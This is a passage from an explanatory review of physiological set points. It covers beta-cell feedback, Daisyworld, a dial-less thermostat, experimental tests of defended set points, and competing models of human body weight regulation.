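d*β*/d*t* = *β*(growth rate at *g* − loss rate at *g*).

Beta-cell mass stops changing only at the glucose level where the two rates are equal, about 5 millimoles per litre. If insulin sensitivity halves, glucose stays slightly high and beta cells multiply until their mass has doubled, which returns glucose to its old level. This takes days to months because the store is living tissue. In the model, the full glucose curve after a meal also returns to its former shape. This fits measurements from people with and without insulin resistance, whose daily insulin patterns look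 alike once scaled by each person's fasting level.

In this model, 5 millimoles per litre is an implicit set point, located where the curves for beta-cell growth and loss cross. Two opposing processes balance there, as they do at a settling point, but they change the number of beta cells, while the quantity held steady is glucose. A lasting rise in the liver's glucose output leads to more insulin and the same fasting glucose once the beta cells have adjusted, whereas more rain raises the level of a lake.

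A crossing point could easily shift, especially since beta cells multiply much more slowly with age. Karin and colleagues propose that the steepness of the loss curve prevents this. In laboratory dishes, the death rate of beta cells from mice and rats drops sharply at around 5 millimoles of glucose per litre. At that steepness, a 50% change in cell production moves the crossing point by less than 10%. The evidence for the slow loop in humans is less direct than for the bacterial circuit, since it rests on a model, animal cells and the scaling of insulin patterns.

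The correction can also reverse. In Topp's model, beta cells die faster than they multiply once glucose exceeds a second, higher level, so insulin falls and glucose climbs further. *Evaluating the role of alpha cell dysregulation* criticizes the model for losing beta cells implausibly fast above that level and for letting their mass grow without limit when insulin sensitivity declines slowly.

### Daisyworld

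Andrew Watson and James Lovelock's *Biological homeostasis of the global environment* (1983) describes Daisyworld, an imaginary planet where populations of daisies play the role of the beta cells. Black daisies absorb sunlight and warm their surroundings, and white daisies reflect it and cool theirs. Both grow best at 22.5 °C. Their growth rate falls symmetrically on either side of that temperature, and they don't grow at all below 5 °C or above 40 °C. They compete for the same bare ground and die at the same rate.

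For both populations to hold steady, they must grow equally fast, so the black patches have to be as far above 22.5 °C as the white patches are below it. With Watson and Lovelock's values for reflectivity and heat flow, black patches are always about 10 degrees warmer than white ones. The black patches therefore rest at about 27.5 °C and the white ones at about 17.5 °C, however bright the sun is. The planet's average temperature has no such fixed value:

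| Sunlight (1 = standard) | Planet without daisies | Planet with both kinds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 11 °C | 24.6 °C |
| 1.0 | 27 °C | 21.9 °C |
| 1.2 | 41 °C | 20.1 °C |

In Daisyworld, the planet cools as the sun brightens. A proportional corrector could weaken the sun's effect but never reverse it. The growth of the daisy populations holds the temperatures of the black and white patches exactly constant, and the planet's average temperature falls because white daisies cover more of the ground. Both kinds can persist together from about 0.74 to 1.36 times standard sunlight. Above that range, white daisies survive alone until the heat kills them and the temperature jumps.

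Each kind of daisy can move the temperature in only one direction. Theorists call control by two such opposing effects *rein control*, because a rider can pull on a rein but not push on it, so steering a horse takes a rein on each side. *Structural Stability Properties of Antithetic Integral (Rein) Control with Output Inhibition* (2022) applies the term to antithetic circuits that, unlike the basic circuit, can inhibit their output.

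Lovelock had earlier proposed that life on Earth helps to keep the planet habitable. Critics such as Richard Dawkins objected that natural selection gives organisms no reason to look after a planet. Daisyworld meets that objection because each daisy responds only to its own patch. But it assumes that whatever helps a daisy locally also stabilizes the planet's temperature, and that the temperature at which daisies grow best never changes. In 1998 Robertson and Robinson let that temperature evolve. The daisies adapted to the changing conditions, and the regulation broke down. Lenton and Lovelock replied in 2000 that real organisms can adapt only within limits, and that the model regulates temperature again when it includes such limits. The dispute shows that an implicit target can depend heavily on parameters assumed to be fixed.

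### A thermostat with an unpredictable set point

Feketa, Birkoben and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial homeostatic temperature regulation via bio-inspired feedback mechanisms*, built an electronic thermostat without a dial. As a metal plate warms up, one circuit produces voltage spikes faster and another produces them more slowly. Spikes from one circuit charge a capacitor and spikes from the other discharge it. The capacitor's voltage, shifted and amplified, drives a device that can heat or cool the plate. The set point is the temperature at which the charging and discharging cancel. The builders couldn't calculate it beforehand because it depends on the whole circuit in a complicated way, so they adjusted one voltage until the plate settled near room temperature.

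With a lamp heating the surroundings to more than 40 °C, the plate stayed at about 29 °C. It warmed up when the researchers disconnected the feedback and returned to that temperature when they reconnected it. The two spiking circuits also inhibit each other, and when the researchers changed the strengths of these connections, the plate settled at about 27 °C. Feketa and colleagues describe this both as a lower set point and as better resistance to the disturbance. Since the lamp was on throughout, the single reading is consistent with either description. They also note that a set point exists without these connections, so the connections are one of several influences on it.

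The capacitor's voltage leaks away, so the thermostat does not hold the plate's temperature exactly. Under changing heat, the plate strayed by about 3 degrees with the amplifier's gain at 11. With the gain at 48, it strayed by about 2 degrees, even though the surroundings were 5 degrees hotter in that test.

A system can therefore regulate tightly without a reference signal. How closely it returns to its target depends on whether something in it accumulates the error without leaking, and on whether its effectors have spare capacity. This precision is separate from the value of the target, which can differ between two bacteria that each adapt almost perfectly. Even an engineer who knows every part of a circuit may have to switch it on to find out what temperature it will hold.

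## Which measurements separate a defended set point from an equilibrium?

Physiologists can't read a set point directly from an animal, so they mostly have to disturb the animal and measure what happens. They can use five kinds of test, and two invented systems illustrate what each can reveal.

System A is passive. Its controlled variable *x* drifts towards *x*_open, the value its surroundings favour, at 1 unit an hour for each unit of distance. System B is better insulated and drifts only a tenth as fast, but it has a corrector that pulls *x* towards *r* = 20:

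A: d*x*/d*t* = *x*_open − *x*

B: d*x*/d*t* = 0.1(*x*_open − *x*) + 0.9(20 − *x*).

B's loop gain *G* is 0.9/0.1 = 9. At the start *x*_open is 20 for both.

| Measurement | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resting value at the start | 20 | 20 |
| Value one hour after a push to 25 and release | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| Outside push needed to hold *x* at 25 | 5 per hour | 5 per hour |
| Corrector's output while *x* is held at 25 | none | −4.5 per hour |
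| Resting value after *x*_open rises to 40 | 40 | 22 |
| The same, with any corrector disabled | 40 | 40 |

### Push, release and wait

In the release test, a researcher pushes the variable away from its resting value, stops pushing and sees whether it returns. After a push of 5, both systems are 1.8 units from 20 after one hour and 0.7 units away after two. They return identically because, with *x*_open at 20, B's two terms add up to 20 − *x*, which is A's equation. The speed of return depends on the sum of the passive and corrective rates, while *G* depends on their ratio.

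The evidence people cite most often for a set point in body weight is that weight returns after a disturbance. Speakman and colleagues list this among the model's main supports, noting that people tend to regain weight they lose on a diet and lose weight they gain by overeating. This is weak evidence on its own, because every stable equilibrium has the same property. Failure to return would be more informative, since it would count against both a fixed set point and a single settling point.

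A system's speed of return is informative once we know how fast it would return passively. With its corrector disabled, B would take ten times as long to return. Speakman and colleagues argue similarly that people return to their old weight faster than a passive system with constant average intake would. The review *Turn it off and on again* makes a comparable argument about torpor, a state in which some small animals save energy by letting their bodies cool for hours or days. Mice cool more slowly as they enter torpor than when drugs or physical cooling force their temperature down, which suggests that they control the drop.

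### Measure what the effectors do

In the effort test, the researcher looks for work against a displacement beyond what passive physics explains. This requires measuring the corrector itself, because the outside push needed to hold *x* at 25 is the same for both systems. Only B has a corrector, which is idle at 20 and pulls downwards at 25.

Eating is fairly easy to interpret this way. According to *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain*, force-fed animals keep eating less than usual after the force-feeding ends, until their weight returns to baseline. The 70 kg man in the first section, who always ate the same amount when not dieting, would also have lost any extra weight, but without eating less than usual.

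Energy expenditure is much easier to misread, because a smaller body burns less. Suppose someone who burns 12 megajoules a day loses weight, and a body of the new size and composition should burn 11.2. If the person now burns 10.8, only the 0.4 megajoule difference between expected and actual expenditure is a sign of defence. Measuring the drop from the original 12 would give 1.2 megajoules, three times too much. The expected figure also depends on how much of the lost tissue was fat, since fat burns less than muscle.

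Fischer, Cannon and Nedergaard (2019), in *Leptin*, found a related error in research on obese mice that lack leptin, a hormone from fat tissue that curbs appetite. Many researchers had divided the mice's oxygen use by body weight and concluded that the mice burn too little energy. In one study the obese mice used half as much oxygen per gram as lean mice but weighed twice as much, so obese and lean mice used about the same amount per animal. Dividing by weight is misleading here because stored fat adds weight but hardly any metabolism.

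The experiment can also trigger the response it is meant to detect. Mice without leptin grow fatter than lean mice even when both get the same rations. Fischer and colleagues note that a lean mouse's ration is too little for an obese mouse and tends to send it into torpor. The energy it saves in torpor can go into fat, so the extra fat is not necessarily evidence of a slow metabolism.

Researchers may also measure the wrong variable. The Psychologist describes a general method for finding what someone is controlling by disturbing the person's input in various ways and seeing which actions follow. In Marken's demonstration in *Just Following Instructions*, a person seems to control the size of a disk on a screen, but varying the size of a second disk shows that the person is controlling the relation between the two. An animal that resists a change in weight might likewise be defending its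 fat, its muscle or something that usually varies with them.

### Change the surroundings and leave them changed

The environment test separates A from B most clearly. When *x*_open moves from 20 to 40, A follows it to 40. B moves to (40 + 9 × 20)/10 = 22, because its resting value is a weighted average of *x*_open and *r*. B has shifted by 2 where a passive system would have shifted by 20, and the ratio of the shifts gives the gain:

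2/20 = 1/(1 + *G*), so *G* = 9.

The target follows too. Rearranging the weighted average gives *r* = *x*\* + (*x*\* − *x*_open)/*G*, which is 22 − 18/9 = 20.

*Versatile bipolar temperature controller for custom in vitro applications* applied the same arithmetic to a laboratory device with a known reference. The builders raised its gain until the temperature began to oscillate slightly, and a static error of 1.5% remained. Setting 1/(1 + *G*) equal to 0.015 gives a gain of about 65. As a check, they simulated the device's response to a small change in the reference, and the simulation matched the recorded curve very well with a gain of 58.

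Sunagawa and Takahashi (2016), in *Hypometabolism during Daily Torpor in Mice*, ran an environment test on mice kept at constant room temperatures between 8 and 24 °C, first with food and then without it for a day, which usually induced torpor. In mice with food, each extra degree in the room raised the lowest body temperature by 0.043 degrees, which implies a gain of about 22. In torpid mice the figure was 0.257 degrees, which implies a gain of about 3. These gains are rough, because a small error in a small slope has a large effect on *G*. The reported range for the first slope, 0.024 to 0.063, corresponds to gains from about 41 down to 15.

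Sunagawa and Takahashi also measured oxygen use, as an indicator of heat production, and plotted it against body temperature. They estimated *r* by extending the line to the temperature at which heat production would stop. The estimate was about 36.6 °C in normal mice and 3.8 degrees lower in torpid ones. Torpid mice in a 12 °C room cooled to about 27.4 °C, compared with 35.4 °C normally. With the torpid gain and the normal *r*, the formula gives about 30.5 °C, so the weaker gain explains more of the drop than the lower target does.

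Several things can spoil such a test. A large, slow system may seem to resist a change when it hasn't had time to respond. Correction may also be nonlinear. At 8 °C, for instance, the torpid mice averaged 27.6 °C, warmer than the trend predicted, which suggests that a further defence had started. A second passive influence can also look like a corrector. For each degree of difference, a cellar might exchange nine times as much heat with the surrounding rock as with the outdoor air. If the rock stays at 20 °C, the cellar follows B's equation and the test gives it a gain of 9. Only a check for effort would reveal that nothing in the cellar burns fuel.

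### Disable one effector

If several effectors defend a variable, the others should compensate when one is lost. Suppose one effector supplies 6 of B's gain and another supplies the remaining 3. With *x*_open at 40, disabling the stronger one moves the resting value from 22 to (40 + 3 × 20)/4 = 25. The error grows from 2 to 5, so the weaker effector's output becomes 2.5 times as large.

Extra work by the remaining effectors isn't enough to show defence, though. A tank with two outlets responds the same way when one is blocked, because the level rises until the other carries all the water. The difference is how far the variable moves. If the tank receives 10 litres a minute and each outlet passes 0.25 litres a minute for every litre in the tank, blocking one outlet raises the contents from 20 litres to 40. B moved much less, although it had lost two thirds of its correction. Compensation also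 doesn't show that the effectors share a target or exchange signals, since each may react only to *x*.

The test also needs a load. When *x*_open is 20, switching off all of B's correction changes nothing, because the corrector is idle. Exercise provides a load by heating the body. In *Physical Exercise-Induced Cardiovascular and Thermoregulatory Adjustments Are Impaired in Rats*, researchers exercised rats after removing the nerve supply to arteries in their skin, through which a rat sheds heat. As the title indicates, the operation impaired control of both circulation and temperature. It is difficult to remove a single effector from an animal without disturbing anything else.

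### Compare the thresholds of several effectors

Most effectors have a threshold, the value of the controlled variable at which they start to work. In the rat study, researchers found this threshold by plotting each rat's skin temperature against its core temperature during exercise. Skin temperature rises steeply once the body begins to send more warm blood to the surface, so they fitted one line to the data before the bend and another to the data after it. The lines cross at the threshold, and the slope of the second line measures the effector's sensitivity.

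Effectors can share a reference signal even if their thresholds differ. For example, shivering might start 1 degree below the reference and sweating 1 degree above it. If something lowers the reference by 2 degrees, both thresholds should fall by 2 degrees, whereas the thresholds of independent loops could shift separately.

At room temperature, mice without leptin are 1.5 to 2 degrees cooler than normal mice. If this reflected one lower set point, they should also prefer cooler places. Yet on a metal floor that is warm at one end and cool at the other, they mostly chose the same temperature as normal mice, although Fischer and colleagues mention one study with a different result. In their explanation, the lack of leptin lowers the threshold for conserving heat but not the threshold for moving somewhere warmer. They add that independent thresholds can look like one set point if they happen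 to lie close together.

Kaiyala and Ramsay (2018), in *Concentration-related metabolic rate and behavioral thermoregulatory adaptations*, describe effectors that work against each other. Rats that breathe a high concentration of nitrous oxide for the first time become too cold and choose cooler surroundings, which fits a single lowered set point. After repeated sessions the gas makes them too hot instead, mainly because they produce more heat, but they still choose cooler surroundings. A single set point can hardly explain both the extra heat production and the preference for cooler surroundings.

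Thresholds that shift together are harder to interpret than thresholds that shift separately. If several effectors depend on one sensor and the sensor drifts, all their thresholds shift together even though no reference signal has changed. A treatment that acts directly on one effector can also separate its threshold from the rest. Such a direct effect is a less likely explanation for the nitrous oxide result, because the two responses go in opposite directions.

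### Moving targets, idle zones and memory

A set point may change. Wood (2025), in *Perspective*, uses Nicholas Mrosovsky's term *rheostasis* for cases in which an animal still defends a level, but a different one. Hibernation is an example. Sunagawa and Takahashi cite measurements in yellow-bellied marmots in which *r* was 36 to 37 °C in the active state and 6 to 10 °C in hibernation, when heat production was also roughly 90% less sensitive.

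A shift in *r* during an environment test distorts the estimate of gain. If B's *r* rose to 24 while *x*_open rose to 40, B would settle at 25.6, and the ratio of the shifts would give an estimated gain of 2.6 instead of 9. Researchers can also explain away any result by assuming that the set point moved. *Molecular Mechanisms Against Successful Weight Loss and Promising Treatment Options in Obesity* reports evidence that long overeating can raise the set point for weight. Speakman and colleagues object that a set point that changes with marriage or television viewing isn't "set". Their objection is fair when the only evidence for a new set point is a new weight. It no longer applies if the effort test finds opposition to changes in both directions around the new weight, as it would in B after a change of *r*.

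Other systems may correct the variable only outside two limits. Speakman and Hall call the range between them a zone of indifference. Suppose B has a corrector that works only below 15 and above 25, with a gain of 9 outside those limits. If *x*_open rises from 20 to 24, *x* rises by the same amount, so the gain appears to be zero. If *x*_open rises from 20 to 40, *x* rests at (40 + 9 × 25)/10 = 26.5, and the apparent gain is 2.1, which matches neither the gain inside the zone nor the gain outside it. A rise from 40 to 60 moves *x* by only 2 and gives the correct 9. So a researcher has to try changes of several sizes, in both directions. Torpid mice may behave like this. *Turn it off and on again* reports that they usually stay about two degrees warmer than their surroundings but defend a minimum of 16 to 19 °C. Some physiologists consider such gaps in regulation common, and the 2026 review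 *Beyond canonical homeostasis* describes "intermittently unregulated" physiology as the norm.

A passive system can also have several resting values. Take

d*x*/d*t* = −*k*(*x* − 20)(*x* − 25)(*x* − 30),

where *k* is a positive constant. It has stable resting values at 20 and 30, with a tipping point at 25. After a push from 20 to 24 it returns, but after a push to 26 it goes on to 30 and stays there. An observer might think that the push had reset a set point, although nothing in the system has changed except *x*. A second push can tell the two apart. Move *x* from 30 down to 22 and let go: the system with two resting values falls to 20, while one whose set point really is 30 climbs back.

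This matters for claims that the body remembers its highest weight. *Obesity*, a 2025 review, cites evidence that an epigenetic memory in fat tissue (lasting chemical marks that affect how cells use their genes) works against weight change. *Physiological and Epigenetic Features of Yoyo Dieting and Weight Control* examines whether such an "obesogenic memory" causes regain, and notes that studies disagree about whether a set point exists. Regain after a modest diet is equally consistent with a raised set point, a second resting value or an unchanged environment.

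### What outside measurements leave open

The five tests can show that something opposes change, how strongly, and around what value, but not whether a signal represents that value or a set of parameters produces it. As with the tanks in the first section, B's equation fits both kinds of machine. A machine that subtracts *x* from a stored 20 and one that combines a constant push of 18 with a pull of 0.9*x* give the same results in every row of the table, and for any other disturbance of *x* or its surroundings.

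Measurements taken outside the body may not locate a change inside it either. Sunagawa and Takahashi found that heat production became less sensitive in torpor, but their data couldn't show whether the brain was signaling for less heat or the tissues were failing to respond to its signals.

To find a reference signal, researchers have to work inside the loop. They would look for activity that stays steady when they displace the variable but changes when the defended value changes, and then set that activity artificially. If the defended value moved to match and the gain stayed the same, they would have good evidence of a reference signal. If the target is in the parameters, they would have to change the strength of a connection or an effector to move it, as Feketa and colleagues did when they altered the connections between their thermostat's sensing circuits. But moving the target this way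 doesn't rule out a reference signal, because a drifting sensor also moves the target of an ordinary thermostat, which does have a reference signal.

Some experiments already use this kind of intervention. In *Prolonged activation of EP3 receptor-expressing preoptic neurons underlies torpor responses*, researchers gave mice a drug that activated a group of neurons in the preoptic area, a brain region that helps control body temperature. In a room at about 22 °C, the mice's body temperature fell from about 36 °C to between 24 and 27 °C and stayed low for one to three days or longer. *Thermal challenge and food intake* interprets cooling caused by a related group of neurons as a regulated shift of the set point.

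A drop in body temperature measured at one room temperature doesn't show whether the set point or the gain fell. Given the normal values from Sunagawa and Takahashi, a mouse at 25.5 °C in a 22 °C room might have a set point that fell to about 25.7 °C with its gain unchanged, or a gain that fell to about 0.3 with its set point unchanged. Cooling the room to 12 °C would distinguish the two explanations, because the formula predicts a body temperature of about 25 °C in the first case and about 18 °C in the second.

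Wood proposes a different kind of intervention for hibernation, involving tanycytes, cells that line a fluid-filled cavity in the brain and can detect nutrients in the fluid. Wood suggests that the number of hair-like cilia on these cells changes with the seasons, making the cells more or less sensitive, which would shift the defended state. If so, deleting genes that the cilia need should disrupt preparation for hibernation. Wood writes that it is still unknown how animals alter their set points.

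## Which models explain why body weight stays stable?

An adult eats tons of food in midlife and often gains only about 10 kg. *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain* puts the energy error behind that gain at about 0.2% and takes such accuracy as a sign that the body regulates its weight, as many researchers have done with similar figures. But a small error would also be expected if nothing controlled appetite.

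### The energy error

Speakman and colleagues estimate the energy surplus of an average 45-year-old man in western Europe. He burns about 5,180 megajoules (MJ) a year and gains half a kilogram. If the gain is fat tissue, it contains about 350 g of lipid, which stores 13.8 MJ, so he eats 0.27% more energy than he burns. Spread evenly over the year, the surplus is 38 kilojoules (kJ) a day, roughly the energy used to walk 150 metres. More refined computer models give an estimate of 74 kJ a day.

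We can infer little about any particular day from an annual average. Speakman and colleagues note that he might hold his weight for months and gain most of the half kilogram in a few bursts, or that his energy intake might match his expenditure very poorly from day to day and balance it only over much longer periods.

The percentage is also less impressive than it looks, because it divides the energy he stored by the much larger amount that passed through him. Any body whose weight changes little over a year will have a small error, whatever keeps the weight steady, so the error restates that his weight is stable without explaining why.

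*Obesity*, the 2025 review cited earlier for its claim about memory in fat tissue, calculates that eating one slice of bread a day beyond a person's needs would add 20 kg in ten years. Since this doesn't happen in practice, the review infers that regulatory mechanisms must exist. But the calculation assumes that a person who has gained 20 kg needs no more energy than before.

### Why rising expenditure can steady weight by itself

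A heavier body burns more energy because it has more living tissue and takes more work to move. In 1977, Payne and Dugdale used this fact to build a mathematical model of body weight. The example below uses a simple version of their model, with invented but plausible numbers.

Take the first section's 70 kg man, who eats and burns 12 MJ a day. Suppose that each extra kilogram raises his daily expenditure by 0.1 MJ, so that at a weight of *W* kilograms he burns 5 + 0.1*W* MJ a day. Suppose also that each kilogram he gains stores 30 MJ, which is about right for a gain that is 70% fat, given the energy densities in Müller and colleagues. If he eats *I* MJ a day, then

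30 d*W*/d*t* = *I* − (5 + 0.1*W*),

and his weight settles at (*I* − 5)/0.1. At 12 MJ that is 70 kg. If he starts eating 12.5 MJ a day and never stops, it is 75 kg.

| Time since intake rose by 0.5 MJ a day | Gain if expenditure stayed at 12 MJ | Gain if expenditure rises with weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 6.1 kg | 3.5 kg |
| 2 years | 12.2 kg | 4.6 kg |
| 5 years | 30.4 kg | 5.0 kg |
| 10 years | 60.8 kg | 5.0 kg |

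The same reasoning applies to the slice of bread. At 30 MJ per kilogram, gaining 20 kg in ten years takes a surplus of 0.16 MJ a day. In this model, eating an extra 0.16 MJ a day adds only 1.6 kg, because the larger body then burns all the extra energy. No regulation of appetite is needed to explain why the other 18.4 kg is not gained.

The model also reproduces the tiny error between intake and expenditure. If the man's intake rises by 0.05 MJ a day each year, after a few years he is gaining half a kilogram a year and eating about 41 kJ a day more than he burns, an error of 0.3%. Over a decade his intake rises by 0.5 MJ a day, or 4%, but the error stays small because his expenditure rises in response.

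Researchers call this the *dynamic equilibrium* model. It is the lake from the first section, with food as the rain and expenditure as the outflow. Speakman and colleagues say that one flow has to depend on the size of the store, and some part of the other flow has to be independent of it. The independent part could be physical activity instead of food. In *Body weight regulation models in humans*, Fernández-Verdejo, Ravussin and Galgani observe that most adults' weight fluctuates by less than 5%, and that explaining this doesn't require any feedback on eating or energy output.

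The model's great advantage is that it easily explains the spread of obesity since the 1980s. Larger portions, more energy-dense food and less physical work all raise the weight at which energy intake and expenditure balance. Its main difficulty is that people seem to resist weight change more strongly than it predicts, for instance by overeating after a period of starvation.

Some people stay lean in an environment where others become obese, and genes account for roughly 65% of the variation in body mass index (BMI), which is weight divided by the square of height. Speakman and colleagues also object that it is unclear how this fits a settling point that the environment determines. This objection seems weaker than the first, because genes could change the numbers in the equation. A man who burns 0.3 MJ a day less than his neighbour at every weight, and eats the same food, will settle 3 kg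 heavier.

### Kennedy's lipostat and the discovery of leptin

In 1953 Kennedy proposed that fat tissue releases a signal that the brain compares with a target level of fatness. If the signal is too strong, the person eats less or burns more energy until fat falls, and if it is too weak, the reverse happens. In this classic set-point model, called the *lipostat*, fat mass is the controlled variable, the target is the reference signal, and the brain contains the comparator.

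A proportional lipostat is easy to add to the equation above. Suppose the man eats 0.4 MJ a day less for each kilogram above a target of 70 kg, and 0.4 MJ more for each kilogram below it. If tempting food adds 0.5 MJ a day to what he would otherwise eat, he settles at 71 kg instead of 75 kg. The loop gain is 0.4/0.1 = 4, so the shift is a fifth of the passive shift.

Kennedy's signal was hypothetical until 1994, when researchers discovered the fat hormone leptin. Leptin acts on brain regions that physiologists already associated with energy balance. People who lack working leptin genes eat voraciously and become extremely obese. The discovery prompted many reviews that revived the lipostat model, which still has supporters. *Metabolic and appetitive regulation of adipocyte mass during treatment of obesity* defends the model, but describes a set point as a narrow healthy range instead of a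 single value.

Leptin, however, would be the measurement in Kennedy's loop, so its discovery left the reference signal as hypothetical as before. According to Geary, Wirtshafter and Davis argued in 1977 that a set point for weight would be a process in the brain, and that only finding that process would justify believing in a set point. Forty years later, Geary wrote that nobody had found it. Wirtshafter and Davis's own model also needs some signal of body weight to restrain eating, so leptin fits it as well as it fits the lipostat.

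Leptin is also an imperfect signal of body fat. Obese people have plenty of it, and daily injections reduce weight much less than expected if it were the main signal in a lipostat. Its level also responds to recent eating, which varies a lot from day to day. Speakman and colleagues compare this to a thermostat whose sensor is repeatedly splashed with hot and cold water. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues cite a study with the opposite problem, in which people's leptin did not change after two days of diets that made them store or lose fat. A long-term average of leptin might still adjust the brain's sensitivity, but Speakman and colleagues say that this is uncertain and that the reviews of the 1990s proposed something else.

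Most people in western countries gain weight through most of their lives, which is the hardest fact for the lipostat model to explain. One proposed explanation is that the brain becomes less responsive to leptin in obese people, a condition called leptin resistance. Another is that the lipostat works in only one direction. Müller and colleagues describe a version in which the brain responds when leptin falls below a threshold but not when people overeat. Such a lipostat would protect against starvation but allow gradual weight gain.

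### Three meanings of "settling point"

Wirtshafter and Davis introduced feedback without a reference signal partly to explain the body weight of brain-damaged rats. Rats with damage to one part of the hypothalamus (a region at the base of the brain) maintain a lower weight than before, and rats with damage to another part maintain a higher one. The damage seemed to have moved a set point, but Geary shows how changing the strength of feedback would have the same effect. The heavier rats were also fussy about food, and when it tasted bad enough they weighed no more than normal rats. The settling-point model can explain this by a weaker drive to eat, while the set-point model has no ready explanation.

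Researchers disagree about what "settling point" means. Wirtshafter and Davis used it for feedback on eating, while Speakman and colleagues and Müller and colleagues use it for the passive case. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues call the passive case dynamic equilibrium and reserve "settling point" for a system that resists change, but less efficiently than a set point would.

The choice affects what the evidence can refute. Overeating after weight loss would refute dynamic equilibrium with a fixed intake, but Wirtshafter and Davis's model predicts it. The third meaning is also imprecise. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues contrast a settling point, where weight stabilizes at a new level, with a set point, where it returns to the old one. But under a lasting change, a proportional lipostat also stabilizes weight at a new level, as it did for the man at 71 kg. Geary asks why anyone should call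 a weight a set point if the body doesn't stabilize there.

### Models that include the environment

De Castro and Plunkett's *general model of intake regulation* (2002) treats eating as the sum of many influences. Some of them, mostly environmental, affect how much a person eats without being affected in return, as the size of a restaurant's portions might. The model calls these uncompensated factors. Compensated factors, which are mostly physiological, both affect eating and respond to it. In words,

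intake = sum of (uncompensated factor × its weight) + sum of (compensated factor × its weight).

Each factor has a "weight", meaning how strongly it influences a particular person, and genes help determine that weight. Speakman and colleagues describe a simulation in which de Castro doubled one uncompensated factor, and body weight oscillated before settling 7% higher. When that factor had a smaller weight, body weight rose less. The model contains no set point for body weight, but eating increases after a temporary loss until body weight returns to its previous level. The model has so many adjustable parts that it is hard to see what observation would count against it. Speakman and colleagues instead criticize it for treating energy expenditure as just another compensated factor.

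Hall and Guo (2017), in *Obesity Energetics*, compared several models of weight and favoured one with a set point. As Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues summarise it, this model has a set body weight that the environment or the strength of the body's response can modify. A proportional lipostat already behaves rather like this, since a more tempting environment holds weight above the reference and a weaker response lets it rise further. It is again hard to show that a reference exists, because feedback without one could produce the same curve.

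The *operating point* model, which Speakman and Hall list as the "operation point" model, separates the feedback loop into the effect of food intake on fat and the effect of fat on food intake. Bar, Karin and colleagues (2023), in *Rules for body fat interventions based on an operating point mechanism*, draw these as two lines on a graph of fat against food. The *diet line* shows how much fat an animal ends up with on each fixed ration, which increases with the size of the ration. The *appetite line* shows how much an animal eats in a day when food is unlimited, which decreases as its fat increases. Fat and intake settle where the lines cross.

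Anything that changes how much energy the body burns shifts the diet line. Exercise, for example, should leave an animal leaner but eating more. Anything that changes appetite shifts the appetite line, so blocking leptin should leave an animal fatter and eating more. Its eating should also overshoot at first, because appetite rises at once but the fat that restrains it takes a week or more to build up. Bar and colleagues collected 90 such interventions from 67 publications on rodents and found that most fit these rules. Under dynamic equilibrium with a fixed intake, the appetite line would be flat, and exercise would make animals leaner without making them hungrier.

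In their more detailed version, fat cells release leptin in proportion to the amount of fat multiplied by recent food intake, and appetite drops sharply once leptin reaches a level *K*. If the drop is sharp enough, leptin always settles at *K*. Fat times intake is then constant, so an animal whose exercise raises its intake by 10% must end up with about 9% less fat. Leptin stays steady while fat varies. *K* is an implicit set point for leptin because it describes how sensitive appetite is to the hormone and no signal carries it. (The rule doesn't apply below a critical amount of fat, where the animal already eats as much as it can.) Bar and colleagues calibrated the model mainly on rodents, and measuring the two lines in people would require controlling their diets for weeks.

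### Control only at the edges

In the *dual intervention point* model, which Herman and Polivy, Levitsky, and Speakman developed between 1984 and 2007, the body corrects its weight only when it falls below a lower limit or rises above an upper one, so there is no single target. Between the limits is a zone of indifference, as described earlier, where weight is in dynamic equilibrium.

Suppose the man's limits are 60 and 80 kg, and that his energy intake changes by 0.4 MJ a day for each kilogram he is outside them. The table compares this version of him with the two earlier ones, all starting at 70 kg.

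| Lasting change in the drive to eat | Dynamic equilibrium | Lipostat with a target of 70 kg | Two limits, 60 and 80 kg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 MJ a day more | 75 kg | 71 kg | 75 kg |
| 2 MJ a day more | 90 kg | 74 kg | 82 kg |
| 2 MJ a day less | 50 kg | 66 kg | 58 kg |

Speakman and colleagues argue that the model differs from a set point with a wide tolerance because it has no setting in the middle and its two limits are independent of each other. Most thermostats, by contrast, tolerate a small range around their setting. Because the limits are independent, the gap between them can be wide in one person and narrow in another. A man with an upper limit of 100 kg would reach 90 kg in the environment that takes the man in the table to 82 kg. The model can therefore explain both why populations have grown heavier and why many people have not. It also suggests why geneticists have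 struggled to say whether a gene linked to obesity acts on eating or on expenditure, since the gene might instead act on the position of a limit.

The model has gained support, including from *Protection against overfeeding-induced weight gain is preserved in obesity*. Its weak point is the upper limit. According to *The dual hypothesis of homeostatic body weight regulation*, nobody knows how the body keeps its weight below this limit, though researchers know more about how it resists starvation.

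### Starvation, predators and drifting genes

Speakman's argument for two limits is evolutionary. An animal with too little fat risks starving when food runs out, and one with too much is easier for predators to catch. *Obesity*, an evolutionary review with the same title as the one on the slice of bread, explains why these dangers should produce two limits instead of one ideal weight. Over a wide middle range, each bit of extra fat lowers the risk of starving about as much as it raises the risk of being eaten, so natural selection does not strongly favour any one value. Only unrealistically strong effects of fat on survival would produce tight control around a single point. The best point would also keep changing as the risks changed.

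Speakman argues that about 2 million years ago our ancestors had fire, weapons and larger social groups, so predators stopped being much of a threat. Mutations that raised the upper limit no longer led to deaths from predation, so they could spread or vanish by chance, a process called genetic drift. This would explain why upper limits differ between people today. The "drifty gene" hypothesis competes with Neel's "thrifty genotype" hypothesis of 1962, which holds that famines favoured people who stored fat readily. Wells (2023), in *Natural selection and human adiposity*, reports that geneticists have searched extensively for thrifty genes and found essentially no support for the idea.

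Higginson, McNamara and Houston (2016), in *Fatness and fitness*, challenged the idea of independent limits. They computed the best strategy for an imaginary animal that must choose at each step whether to rest or to forage, when it may find food or meet a predator. The fatter the animal is, the more likely an attack is to kill it. If switching between the two activities is safe, the best strategy has a single threshold of body fat, below which the animal forages and above which it rests. If switching is dangerous, there are two thresholds, and between them the animal continues whatever it was doing.

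This differs from the dual intervention point model in two ways. First, when an animal can feed only while foraging, its reserves keep moving back and forth between the two thresholds, like the temperature of a room whose furnace switches fully on and off. Second, the thresholds move together. If predators become rarer, both rise, and the whole population gets fatter without a long tail of very fat individuals. Higginson and colleagues conclude that the loss of predators would not have let the upper limit drift on its own.

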